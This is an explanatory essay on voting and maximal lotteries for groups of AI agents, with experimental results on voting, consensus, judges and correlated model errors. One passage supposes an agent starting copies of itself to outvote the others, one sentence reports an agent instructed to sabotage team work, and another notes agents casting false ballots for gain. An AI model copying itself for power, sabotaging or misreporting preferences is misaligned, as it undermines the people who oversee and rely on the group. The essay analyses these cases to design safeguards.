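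Suksompong describes a refinement that scores each selected option by its margin of victory, the fewest comparisons one would have to reverse to remove it from the selection. It doesn't help with the four-job ballot because every job has a margin of one. Reversing D over T leaves only T in the top cycle, and reversing T over R leaves only R.

In the running example, the top-cycle version leaves T and S tied, even though Agent 3 has stated which of the two it prefers. A majority vote between the tied jobs would use that preference and pick T by two votes to one. It would also keep support monotonicity for two-way ties, because extra support for T can't bring a third job into the tie or weaken T against S. But the group would then be counting comparisons anyway, and for a small deployment it is simpler to do so from the start, by asking about each pair several times, in both orders, and applying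 a rule such as maximin to the results. Yang's top-cycle rule makes more sense when a cycle probably means that the agent can't separate its best few options, because the rule treats those options as equally good and still counts the agent's opposition to the rest.

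## What if the group can divide its time or resources between options?

The rules so far pick one job or leave the choice open. But three agents sharing 100 accelerator hours could split the hours between jobs. If each of three jobs loses to another by the same margin, as in Condorcet's paradox, giving each a third of the hours is an obvious compromise. Arrow suggested in 1951 that his paradox might disappear if groups could choose probability mixes of options. Brandl and Brandt proved that it does if preferences need not be transitive. Only one rule then treats all agents equally and meets Arrow's Pareto and independence conditions, and it works even when agents have cyclic preferences.

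A mix is a list of shares that add up to one, such as half T and half S. The shares can be chances in a random draw, or portions of time or money.

### Comparing mixes

Suppose an agent ranks T over R over S. This ranking doesn't determine whether it prefers R to an even mix of T and S. Under Brandl and Brandt's rule, one job is drawn at random from each mix, and the agent prefers the mix that is more likely to produce the job it likes better. Here the agent is indifferent, because the even mix produces T, which it prefers to R, half the time and S, which it likes less than R, the other half. If T's share rises to two thirds, the agent prefers the mix.

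Mixing options also works for an agent whose preferences form a cycle. An agent that prefers T to S, S to R, and R to T has no best job, but it has a best mix, a third of each. A random draw from that mix is as likely to be better than any given job as it is to be worse. Brandl and Brandt use this to answer the money pump argument, since an agent that could choose any mix from the start would choose this one and have no reason to pay for a swap.

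To compare two mixes for the whole group, one also draws an agent at random. The group prefers mix p to mix q if that agent is more likely to prefer the job from p than the job from q. In terms of majority margins, p's expected margin over q is

sum over all pairs of jobs x and y: (x's share in p) × (y's share in q) × (margin of x over y).

The group prefers p if this sum is positive. For two single jobs, this is majority voting, so the group's preferences can still be cyclic. However, there is always at least one mix, called a maximal lottery, that no other mix beats.

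### Finding the shares

The maximal lottery is the solution of a simple game. Two players each secretly name a job, and the one whose job loses the majority vote pays the other the margin. With the ballots from Condorcet's paradox, the game is rock-paper-scissors. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that a player can choose at random with probabilities that avoid losing on average, whatever the opponent does. Those probabilities are the shares in a maximal lottery.

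For the three agents, each job gets a third of the time, or 33 hours and 20 minutes. Any other division loses to at least one of the jobs. For example, a division with more T than R loses to S, because S beats T by the same margin as it loses to R.

The options get different shares when the margins differ. In Brandl and Brandt's main example, 100 delegates choose between four budget proposals. From best to worst, 25 delegates rank them A, B, C, D; 20 rank them B, A, C, D; 45 rank them C, A, D, B; and 10 rank them D, B, C, A.

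| Margin of | over A | over B | over C | over D | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40 | −10 | 80 | 1/6 |
| B | −40 | – | 10 | −10 | 1/6 |
| C | 10 | −10 | – | 80 | 2/3 |
| D | −80 | 10 | −80 | – | 0 |

A beats B by 40, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. The mix must tie with all three. To tie with A, it needs four times as much C as B, because C beats A by 10 and B loses to A by 40. To tie with C, it needs equal amounts of A and B. The shares are therefore 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 2/3 for C. This mix beats D, so D gets nothing.

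In any three-option cycle, each option's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because only B beats it, and B is a risky choice in the game because it loses heavily to A. The Borda count would pick A instead, with 205 points to C's 190.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets everything. In the earlier example where Agent 3's preferences form a cycle, T beats both other jobs and receives all 100 hours. When Agent 3 corrects its preferences, the correction creates a majority cycle and T's share falls to a third. Ties can allow several maximal lotteries, but *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) notes that there is only one when the number of voters is odd and none of them is indifferent between two options. A computer can find the maximal lottery quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

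### Why Arrow's conditions no longer conflict

People usually require a group's preferences to be transitive because a group with a cycle has no best option. Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 1971 that, when the group can choose mixes of options, two milder conditions ensure that there is a best mix. Continuity requires that a strict preference survive very small changes in the shares. Convexity requires, roughly, that someone who prefers each of two mixes to a third also prefer any blend of the two to the third. Brandl and Brandt add a symmetry condition. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which brings the theorem into AI alignment research, explains this condition using the decision theorist Peter Fishburn's remark that the degree to which p is preferred to q equals the degree to which q is preferred to p, with the opposite sign.

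The theorem applies when agents may hold a wide enough range of preferences. With at least four options, a rule that treats agents equally can meet the Pareto and independence conditions only if the agents compare mixes by the imaginary draw. With at least five, the only such rule adds up the agents' comparisons with equal weight. A particular decision may involve fewer than five options, as long as five could come up at some point. If T, R and S were the only possible jobs, this rule would still meet the conditions, but the theorem wouldn't show that it was the only one.

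The first part means that the group can't consider how strongly an agent prefers one job to another. Suppose instead that the agents scored each job from 0 to 1 and the group added the scores. Agent 1 gives T a score of 1 and the other two jobs 0. Agent 2 gives R a score of 1, T a third, and S 0. T then leads R by 4/3 to 1. If Agent 1 raises R's score to a half, R leads by 3/2 to 4/3, although Agent 1 still prefers T to R. When only T and R are available, Agent 1 wants as much T as possible in both cases. The change affects only how Agent 1 compares mixes that include S, and under independence the group can't use those comparisons. This matters in a deployment because an agent that expects a disaster without tests counts no more than one with a slight preference for refactoring.

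Another cost is that even an agent with a perfectly consistent ranking has cyclic preferences over mixes once there are four options. Take an agent that ranks T, R, S and then documentation (D):

- It prefers S to a mix of 2/5 T and 3/5 D, because the mix produces D more often than T.
- It prefers that mix to one of 3/5 R and 2/5 D. The first produces the better job with probability 10/25, and the second with probability 9/25.
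- It prefers the second mix to S, because that mix produces R more often than D.

Brandl and Brandt thus escape Arrow's theorem by allowing both the agents and the group the kind of inconsistency that Arrow excluded. They defend this by arguing that the group still has a best choice, which doesn't change if an option with no share drops out. They also cite experiments by Butler and Pogrebna in which people compared lotteries in roughly this way. Whether language models do so is an open question.

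A maximal lottery can also lose an ordinary vote. If delegates compare options using the imaginary draw, 55 of the 100 prefer proposal B to the mix. The mix still ties with B in expected margin because it is more likely to give the other 45 something they prefer to B.

### Staying away, copying a job and adding a new one

Moulin's theorem on the no-show paradox applies only to rules that pick a single option. In *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer proved that maximal lotteries satisfy participation with any number of options, even though they always elect a Condorcet winner.

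The proof compares p, the result when everyone votes, with q, the result when some agents stay away. Nothing beats p in the whole group, so p's expected margin over q in that group is at least zero. Nothing beats q among the agents who still vote, so p's expected margin over q among them is at most zero. Subtracting the second margin from the first gives the margin among the agents who stayed away, which is therefore at least zero. So a single agent can't prefer q to p by staying away, and the members of a larger group that stays away can't all prefer q. The proof uses only pairwise comparisons, so it also holds for cyclic ballots.

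The guarantee depends on agents comparing mixes by the imaginary draw. Suppose Agent 1, which ranks T over R over S, doesn't vote in the example of Condorcet's paradox. The other two agents agree only that S is better than T, so every mix of R and S is maximal, and a tie-break may give R all the hours. By the imaginary draw, Agent 1 is indifferent between this and the equal split among the three jobs that results when it votes. But if it considers R almost as good as T and S worthless, it does much better by not voting.

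Adding a near-copy of one option also leaves the other options' shares unchanged in a maximal lottery. Suppose an agent wants more testing and proposes a slightly worse test run, T2, which everyone ranks directly below T. Under the Borda count, T, R and S were tied, but adding T2 makes T win with six points, against five for S, four for R and three for T2. The maximal lottery still gives T, R and S a third each. If the agents disagreed about which test run was better, the two might divide T's third between them, but R and S would keep their shares.

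Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that, when agents rank the options and under mild technical conditions, only maximal lotteries have this resistance to copies, always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, and keep the same mix when two separate groups that would each choose it merge. Someone who controls the process therefore can't change a result by merging two groups that agree on it, or dilute an option's share by adding copies of its rival.

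Adding an option that isn't a copy can have a much larger effect. *Distortion in Online Voting* (Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) shows this with the rankings from Condorcet's paradox. When only T and R are available, two of the three agents prefer T, so T gets all the hours. Adding S creates the majority cycle and raises R's share from zero to a third, although no agent has changed its mind about T and R. This doesn't violate independence, because the group still prefers T to R when it compares only those two. But it gives Agent 2, which ranks R over S over T, a good reason to propose S.

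Random dictatorship, which picks an agent at random and adopts its favourite option, avoids this problem. A new option can take first places away from existing options but can't give them any. Ghasemi and colleagues use this property to run the rule when options arrive one at a time and the group can't go back to one it has rejected. Their method doesn't work for maximal lotteries. However, random dictatorship requires every agent to have a favourite, and an agent with a three-job cycle doesn't have one. Even when one job is a Condorcet winner, the rule can give most of the hours to other jobs.

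### More support but a smaller share

For mixes, the natural version of support monotonicity is that moving an option up in some agents' rankings never reduces its share. Maximal lotteries violate this. Suppose the 20 delegates who rank B, A, C, D move A to the top. A's margin over B doubles to 80, and the shares of A, B and C become 1/10, 1/10 and 4/5. A loses two fifths of its share even though more delegates now rank it first. C gains because B, the only proposal that beats it, now loses to A by a larger margin.

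With cyclic ballots, a job can lose time by gaining support even when there are only three agents and three jobs. In the example of Condorcet's paradox, suppose Agent 2 comes to prefer T to R but still prefers R to S and S to T. T now beats R by three votes to none, and the other two margins are still one. T's share falls from 33 hours to 20, and S's rises to 60. This can't happen if all three agents have rankings, because any extra support for T makes it the Condorcet winner. A developer who trains an inconsistent agent to value testing more may therefore get less testing.

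A weaker guarantee does hold. If agents come to prefer T to R and change nothing else, T's share can't fall relative to R's. The proof is the same as for participation, except that the changed comparison replaces the missing ballots. In both examples, the two options lose the same proportion of their shares.

A group could avoid the drop in the three-job example by counting only which option wins each pairwise vote, not the size of the majority. Each option in a three-option cycle then gets a third. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, point out that this makes the rule unresponsive. Suppose 49 of 100 agents rank S, T, R, another 48 rank T, R, S, and the other three rank R, S, T. This rule gives R a third of the hours even though 97 agents prefer T to it. If the size of each majority counts, R gets 4 per cent and S gets 94.

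Brandl and colleagues also proved that, for agents with rankings, only the version with margins is always efficient, meaning that no other mix would be better for some agents and at least as good for all the others. So a job gets no hours if everyone prefers some other job to it. But this can fail with cyclic ballots. If all three agents prefer T to R, R to S, and S to T, the rule gives R a third of the hours although everyone prefers T to R.

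The shares can also shift even if no majority changes direction. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) shows this for comparisons of AI models, where a small change in the population of voters can noticeably change the mix. It proposes choosing the mix with the best worst-case result across a range of plausible populations. In a deployment, random variation in the agents' answers could have the same effect, which is another reason to ask each question several times.

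### When false ballots pay

If there is a Condorcet winner, no single agent with a ranking can gain by submitting a false one, as Brandl and colleagues proved. This again assumes that agents compare mixes by the imaginary draw. Without a Condorcet winner, an agent may be able to gain just by swapping its two least favourite options. One of their examples translates into four jobs:

- Agent 1 ranks R, D, S, T.
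- Agent 2 ranks S, T, R, D.
- Agent 3 ranks T, D, R, S.

With honest ballots, R, S and T get a third of the hours each, and D gets none. If Agent 3 falsely ranks S above R, the majority between those two jobs reverses, and T, S and D get a third each. D's hours replace R's, and Agent 3 prefers D to R. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022) proved in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* that no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof under these preferences when there are four or more options, though some such rules are when there are three or fewer.

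How much this matters depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. In Brandl and colleagues' simulations with five agents and five options, a Condorcet winner existed in about 80 per cent of cases. With 501 agents and 21 options, the figure fell to 31 per cent, but the rule still divided the result among fewer than three options on average. Mixes are probably less common in real elections than in these simulations, but inconsistent agents make them more likely. In the earlier calculation with three agents and three jobs, a single cyclic agent raised the chance of a majority cycle from one in 18 to one in three.

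### Hours are not chances

The theorem treats a third of the hours and a one-in-three chance of all the hours as the same outcome. Comparing mixes by an imaginary draw is at least plausible when the group picks a job at random, because only one job will happen, but it often isn't when the group divides its hours between jobs. Brandl and Brandt acknowledge that their assumptions exclude diminishing returns and options that complement or replace each other.

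Suppose the tests need 60 hours and the refactoring needs 50. If every job gets a third of the hours, neither is finished, and a half-finished refactoring may be worth nothing or leave the software broken. All three agents might prefer any finished job to this result. A random draw that gives each job a one-third chance would give one job all the time it needs.

The model can't represent diminishing returns. If the first 20 hours of testing find most of the bugs, an agent that ranks testing (T) first may still prefer 20 hours of testing and 80 of refactoring to 100 hours of testing. In the model, though, an agent with the ranking T, R, S always wants all the hours to go to T. Only an agent with a cycle or a tie among its top options can rank a balanced division first or joint first.

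One solution is to vote on complete schedules, just as the delegates' proposals are complete budgets. Proposal A gives 40 per cent of the budget to education, 30 to transport, 20 to health and 10 to the military. The maximal lottery blends the proposals into a budget with 25 per cent for education, 26.7 for transport, 30 for health and 18.3 for the military. However, the theorem doesn't allow a proposal that is a mix of others on the ballot, so the agents couldn't vote on all tests, all refactoring, and half of each. Blending can also spoil good schedules. If one schedule gives 60 hours to tests and 40 to the feature, and another gives 50 to refactoring and 50 to the feature, an even blend gives only 30 hours to tests and 25 to refactoring, so it finishes neither.

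Dividing the hours therefore makes most sense for work that is useful in any amount, such as searching for bugs in different parts of the code. A deployment can check whether the model fits by asking the agents whether they would rather give all the hours to one job than use the computed division. If they all prefer the same job to the division, the model doesn't fit, and the group should choose that job.

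For jobs that are worthless unless finished, using the shares as odds in a lottery is better than dividing resources by them. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* suggests, however, that lotteries suit small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues have lunch, better than a presidential election. When the stakes are high and the decision won't recur, agents that dislike risk may prefer a guaranteed compromise.

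There is also an argument for randomising even in a single decision, based on a model in which agents and options are points in space, each agent prefers closer options, and the voting rule uses only the agents' rankings. As Ghasemi and colleagues explain, no rule that picks an option without randomising can guarantee that the total distance from the agents to the chosen option is less than three times the minimum. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) reports that earlier rules with a guarantee below three all combine maximal lotteries with another rule. But an agent that prefers closer options never has cyclic preferences, so these guarantees don't cover inconsistent agents.

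A draw must also be final. If an agent can trigger a redraw whenever it dislikes the result, it will eventually get its favourite job, as long as that job has any share.

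## Should the agents vote, discuss until they agree, or let one decide?

Most systems of language-model agents have used much simpler procedures than maximal lotteries. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 such systems. Most either let one agent decide (a leader, judge or planner, for example) or chose the option with the most votes. Every system that used voting counted only each agent's first choice.

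Some systems still use simple votes. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (2026) describes a system for improving search rankings in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 vote on which idea to try next and whether to keep a change to the code. If they disagree about the direction, a human scientist decides. A single model handles the routine work.

### How the procedures work

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compares seven procedures. In each, one model plays three experts, such as a doctor, a scientist and a student, who discuss a question for up to five rounds.

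Three of the procedures aim for consensus. Each agent states whether it agrees with the previous message and can offer a better answer. The discussion stops once more than half, more than 66 per cent or all of the agents agree, depending on the procedure.

In the other four, the agents can hold on to different answers. They discuss for three rounds and then vote on all the proposals. If the vote is tied, they discuss for another round and vote again. Only the ballot differs:

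- Simple voting: each agent votes for one answer.
- Approval voting: each agent votes for as many answers as it likes.
- Ranked voting: each agent orders the answers, and the one with the best combined rank wins.
- Cumulative voting: each agent divides up to 25 points among the answers.

*MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) adds a judge procedure, in which one agent reads all the proposals and either picks one or writes a new answer based on them.

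Approval voting produced no decision in 59 per cent of cases, because the agents often approved every answer. Ranked voting hides cyclic preferences, because an agent that has them must drop one of those preferences to write a ranking.

### Voting against consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues found that, on average, voting beat consensus by 13.2 percentage points on three reasoning tasks, while consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on three knowledge tasks. On the reasoning tasks, voting led by 26.4 points on murder mysteries and 13.1 on reading comprehension, but by only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of reasoning. Consensus did worse than a single agent on the first two of these tasks.

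Consensus groups stopped talking after 1.4 rounds on average and voting groups after 3.4, but longer discussion doesn't seem to help in itself. When the researchers varied the number of rounds before a vote from one to ten on the multi-step questions, accuracy tended to fall slightly, although it jumped in the tenth round.

*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on 264 yes-or-no questions about whether a statute supports a legal claim. Two models with about 30 billion parameters did better with consensus, and two with 8 billion did better with voting. The researchers suggest that stronger models correct one another's mistakes, while weaker ones give in too easily.

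| Task | Model | Best result without discussion | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Llama 3 8B | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Llama 3 8B | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Llama 3 8B | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension | Llama 3 8B | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step questions | Llama 3 8B | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
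| Murder mysteries | Llama 3 8B | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |
| Statutes | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.1 | 68.5 | 64.5 |
| Statutes | Qwen3-8B | 83.0 | 89.4 | 87.2 |
| Statutes | Qwen3-30B | 83.5 | 84.8 | 88.5 |
| Statutes | Qwen3-32B | 90.0 | 85.2 | 88.6 |

*Scores in per cent, from Kaesberg and colleagues (first six rows, with approval voting left out of the voting average) and Nguyen and colleagues.*

In the legal study, the larger models did better with consensus even though applying a statute takes reasoning, which makes it hard to maintain that voting suits reasoning and consensus suits knowledge. But the pattern by size is based on only four models, and the gaps of two to four points are not much larger than the variation between runs. For Qwen3-32B, the best result came from asking one model three times and taking the majority answer, with no discussion.

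Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, found the same for five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent averaged 62 per cent, the best form of debate 70 and a vote without debate 72. With Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 72, 74 and 77, but voting beat debate only because of one arithmetic test, and the two were level on the other six benchmarks.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a model of debate. Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 7 and the wrong one a weight of 3, so it answers correctly 70 per cent of the time. It then hears five answers from agents like itself and adds one to an answer's weight each time it hears that answer. On average, it hears the right answer 3.5 times and the wrong one 1.5 times. The weights become 10.5 and 4.5, so on average the agent is still right 70 per cent of the time, although a particular debate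 can move it towards either answer.

The agents in this model count answers without weighing arguments. Discussion could produce better answers if the agents know different things or can spot flaws in one another's reasoning.

### Discussion between different models

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) tested groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The groups estimated how many disks were in a jar, rated research papers and forecast results at the 2026 football World Cup. In all three tasks, the estimate a group agreed on was more accurate than the average of its members' initial estimates. For the jars, discussion also worked better than just showing the models one another's numbers. But groups made up of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussing jars or papers.

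Even so, the best single model beat the mixed groups on each of these tasks. Google's model was best on the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's on the paper task, so a designer would have needed to know in advance which model to trust for each task.

Knowing who the expert is may not be enough if the agents still decide together. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in teams of four that discussed for four rounds and then took a majority vote. Depending on the benchmark, the teams scored 6 to 41 per cent below their best member, even when the researchers told them who the expert was. Larger teams did worse. In the transcripts, the agents settled on a compromise between the expert's view and the others'. This tendency to compromise also meant that one agent instructed to sabotage the work did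 little damage.

### Letting one agent decide

These results support letting one agent decide alone if it is known to be best at the task, but not appointing an arbitrary agent to read the others' views and decide. Zhao, Wang and Peng had ten copies of a model rank the answers to multiple-choice questions. On one benchmark, a randomly chosen GPT-4 ballot was right 75.6 per cent of the time. Plurality voting was right 82.5 per cent of the time, and an extra copy that read all ten ballots before deciding was right 82.1 per cent of the time. Most of the other models did worse with such a decider than with a vote. When the researchers replaced some agents with random voters, most voting rules remained accurate until four of the ten were random.

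For GPT-4 on that benchmark, the choice of voting rule hardly mattered. Plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and ranked pairs all scored within a point of one another.

In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found judges better suited to logic problems than consensus. Training the judge can also help. In *AgentCDM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to weigh the evidence for and against each proposed answer. With proposals from Mistral 7B, the trained model answered 74 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 61 per cent for the best voting rule. Some of the gain may come from the Qwen model's own knowledge, because it was a different model from the agents it judged.

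### When there is no right answer

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with right answers, so they test how well a group pools its judgments. They reveal little about how it should settle conflicting preferences, as Zhao, Wang and Peng acknowledge. For the agents choosing between tests, refactoring and a feature, whether the last release contains a serious bug is a question of fact, but whether fixing it matters more than a new feature may be a matter of preference.

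*RoundTable* (Cho, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tests a situation closer to a conflict of interests. Three GPT-4o-mini agents divided 100 units of each of three goods, and each agent mainly wanted a different good. In each of ten rounds, they exchanged messages, proposed divisions, and voted on the proposals and the current division.

| Rule | Total benefit, as a share of the maximum | Smallest agent's benefit, as a share of the largest |
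|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 48% | 88% |
| Majority | 80% | 64% |
| Plurality | 77% | 58% |
| Rating on a five-point scale | 80% | 67% |
| Ranking | 78% | 65% |
| Cumulative voting | 78% | 59% |

*Results after ten rounds, averaged over 100 runs.*

Requiring unanimity produced the most equal results but reduced the total benefit by two fifths, because the groups kept the existing division in 93 per cent of rounds. Whether the added equality justifies that reduction depends on whether one agent's gain can make up for another's loss, which we can't determine from accuracy scores.

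The agents in this experiment had conflicting interests, but the researchers gave each one a consistent set of preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models submit false ballots when doing so would get them a better outcome, also assigns preferences to its voters. Neither study shows how these procedures work when an agent's own preferences are inconsistent.

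### Why more voters can be more accurate

The main argument for voting on questions of fact is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) states the theorem for an odd number of voters choosing between two answers. Each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they err independently. Under these conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

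Suppose five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

- exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309;
- exactly four with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360;
- all five with probability 0.7⁵ = 0.168.

The total is 83.7 per cent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives 93.8 per cent for 14 such agents with a coin toss to break ties.

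The paper also shows that the reliability of a particular result depends only on the margin. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, a five-to-nothing vote is right 98.6 per cent of the time, but a three-to-two vote is right only 70 per cent, no more often than a single agent.

If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time but always give the same answer, their majority vote is also right 70 per cent of the time. Copies of a language model don't always agree, but they tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each copy is right 90 per cent of the time on three quarters of questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, where a wrong answer looks attractive, for an overall accuracy of 70 per cent. A majority vote among five copies raises this to only 74.6 per cent. Adding more copies can't raise it above 75 per cent, because extra votes make the wrong answer more likely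 to win on the hard questions.

In Choi and colleagues' model, discussion before a vote can reduce the benefit of having several agents, because agents that hear the same answers become more alike without becoming more accurate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

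Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how many independent voters a panel is worth. For k voters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the formula is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8 per cent, whereas independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong in one case out of eleven.

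People seem to make more varied mistakes than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites typical figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

A majority vote can reject a right answer that some agents have found. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best model. Voting also fails when no agent has the right answer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. No vote among them could exceed 94.8 per cent, because a vote can only select an answer that some agent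 has given. A judge that writes a new answer doesn't face this limit.

Mixing model families gives only limited protection against shared errors. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read verdicts on true-or-false claims from the internal activations of 15 models. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier.

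How often two models make the same error depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent, while keeping the original correlation and lowering both error rates to 15 per cent reduces it to 6.8 per cent. A designer choosing a second model should therefore consider its accuracy before considering who made it.

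### When one agent can have many votes

An agent can also gain power by copying itself if each copy gets a vote. Suppose two agents want to run the tests and Agent 3 wants to ship the feature. If Agent 3 starts two copies of itself, the feature wins by three votes to two. A maximal lottery would then give the feature all the hours, because that rule protects the group against copies of an option but not against copies of a voter.

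The simplest remedy is to give votes to something that agents can't multiply, such as the users or teams they work for, and to have a scheduler outside the agents' control keep the list of voters. All copies working for one team then share its vote. Zhao, Wang and Peng point out that people may value taking part in a vote, whereas language models gain nothing from it, so an extra copy has no claim to a vote on that ground. If three copies work for three users whose priorities conflict, each user has a claim to a vote. But on whether the release contains a bug, the three copies' answers provide little more evidence than one copy's answer.

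For questions of fact, a deployment could instead use Kohli's formula to calculate how many effective votes a group of copies should get. Five copies with a correlation of 0.9 would share about 1.1 votes. The correlation has to be estimated from earlier questions with known answers, and whoever runs the copies could lower it by giving them different prompts or tasks. Counting votes this way limits the power of copies but doesn't make the group's answers much more accurate. Kohli tried two established methods of weighting votes, and they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the right answers.

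Preferences have no error rate, so the formula doesn't apply to them. One could give less weight to agents that usually vote alike, but this would also penalise agents that agree for separate, good reasons.

Requiring unanimity makes copies useless for forcing a decision through, but at the price of the deadlock seen in the exchange experiment.

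## What changes when the group decides again and again?

The agents in a deployment vote again whenever a job ends or one of them proposes a switch. A voting rule that produces a sensible result in each vote can still waste the group's hours over a series of votes, or leave the same agents on the losing side every time.

### Paying to go in a circle

In the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, the majority prefers the tests to refactoring, refactoring to the feature, and the feature to the tests. The group has 100 hours and is running the tests, and each switch uses 2 hours because the new job has to load its own data. As in the stamp collector's money pump, the group can switch from the tests to the feature, then to refactoring, and then back to the tests, which uses 6 hours. After 30 switches, it is running the tests again with 40 hours left. Two of the three agents voted for each switch,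 but all three would rather have kept running the tests from the start.

This can happen without anyone exploiting the group, since a script that calls a vote whenever an agent asks for one is enough. It can also happen when every agent is consistent, as long as the members of each majority care more about the switch than about the two hours.

Looking ahead helps in some cases. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, works through the reasoning for a single agent with cyclic preferences, and it carries over to a majority. Suppose the agents know that there will be at most three votes, in the order above, and that the series ends as soon as they refuse a switch. If they chose refactoring in the second vote, they would go back to the tests in the third and end up with the tests and fewer hours. The majority would rather keep the feature. So the group switches once, to the feature, and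 never spends hours returning to a job it already had.

In a different series of votes, the group loses time even though the agents look ahead. They first vote on whether to give up two hours to lock in the tests. If that fails, they vote on locking in refactoring without giving up any time, and if that fails too, they choose between the feature and the tests. The feature would win the third vote, so refactoring would win the second. The first vote is therefore a choice between the tests with 98 hours and refactoring with 100. Agents 1 and 3 prefer the tests, so the group gives up two hours for something it could have kept without giving up any.

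Gustafsson concludes that a single agent with such preferences is irrational. Here, though, all three agents have consistent rankings but no way to make binding promises. If Agent 3, which ranks S over T over R, could bind itself to support the tests in the third vote, the group would keep the tests without paying. Agent 3 would gain from making this promise but would prefer to break it at the third vote.

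A cruder remedy is to forbid the group from returning to a job it has left. If it started with the tests, it would switch to the feature, then to refactoring, and stop there. It would lose only four hours, but it would be stuck with refactoring, which a majority likes less than the tests.

### Giving every member a veto

The group could also make switching harder. John Wentworth modeled some systems, such as financial markets, as committees in which every member can veto a change. Nobody can pump these systems for money, even though no single ranking describes them. *Why Not Subagents?*, a later essay by Wentworth and a co-author, restates this idea but argues that such committees won't last.

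As in the oligarchies discussed earlier, one member with a ranking is enough to protect the group, because it blocks any switch that doesn't move the group up that ranking. With the rankings from Condorcet's paradox, no switch gets all three votes, so the group keeps running the tests.

Agents that judge each switch separately can block changes that would benefit them all. Suppose two agents are running quick tests (Q), and either can veto a switch. Agent 1 ranks full tests (T) first, Q second and refactoring (R) last. Agent 2 ranks R first, T second and Q last. Both prefer T to Q, but the full tests only work on refactored code, so the group has to refactor first. Agent 1 vetoes the switch to R because it prefers Q, so the group stays with the quick tests. Even if Agent 1 allowed that switch, Agent 2 would veto the next one, from R to T, because R is its favourite.

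*Why Not Subagents?* uses the same pattern of preferences, with pizza toppings instead of jobs, and proposes a contract. Agent 1 gives up its veto over the move from Q to R, and in exchange Agent 2 gives up its veto over the move from R to T. The pair now acts on a single ranking, T over R over Q.

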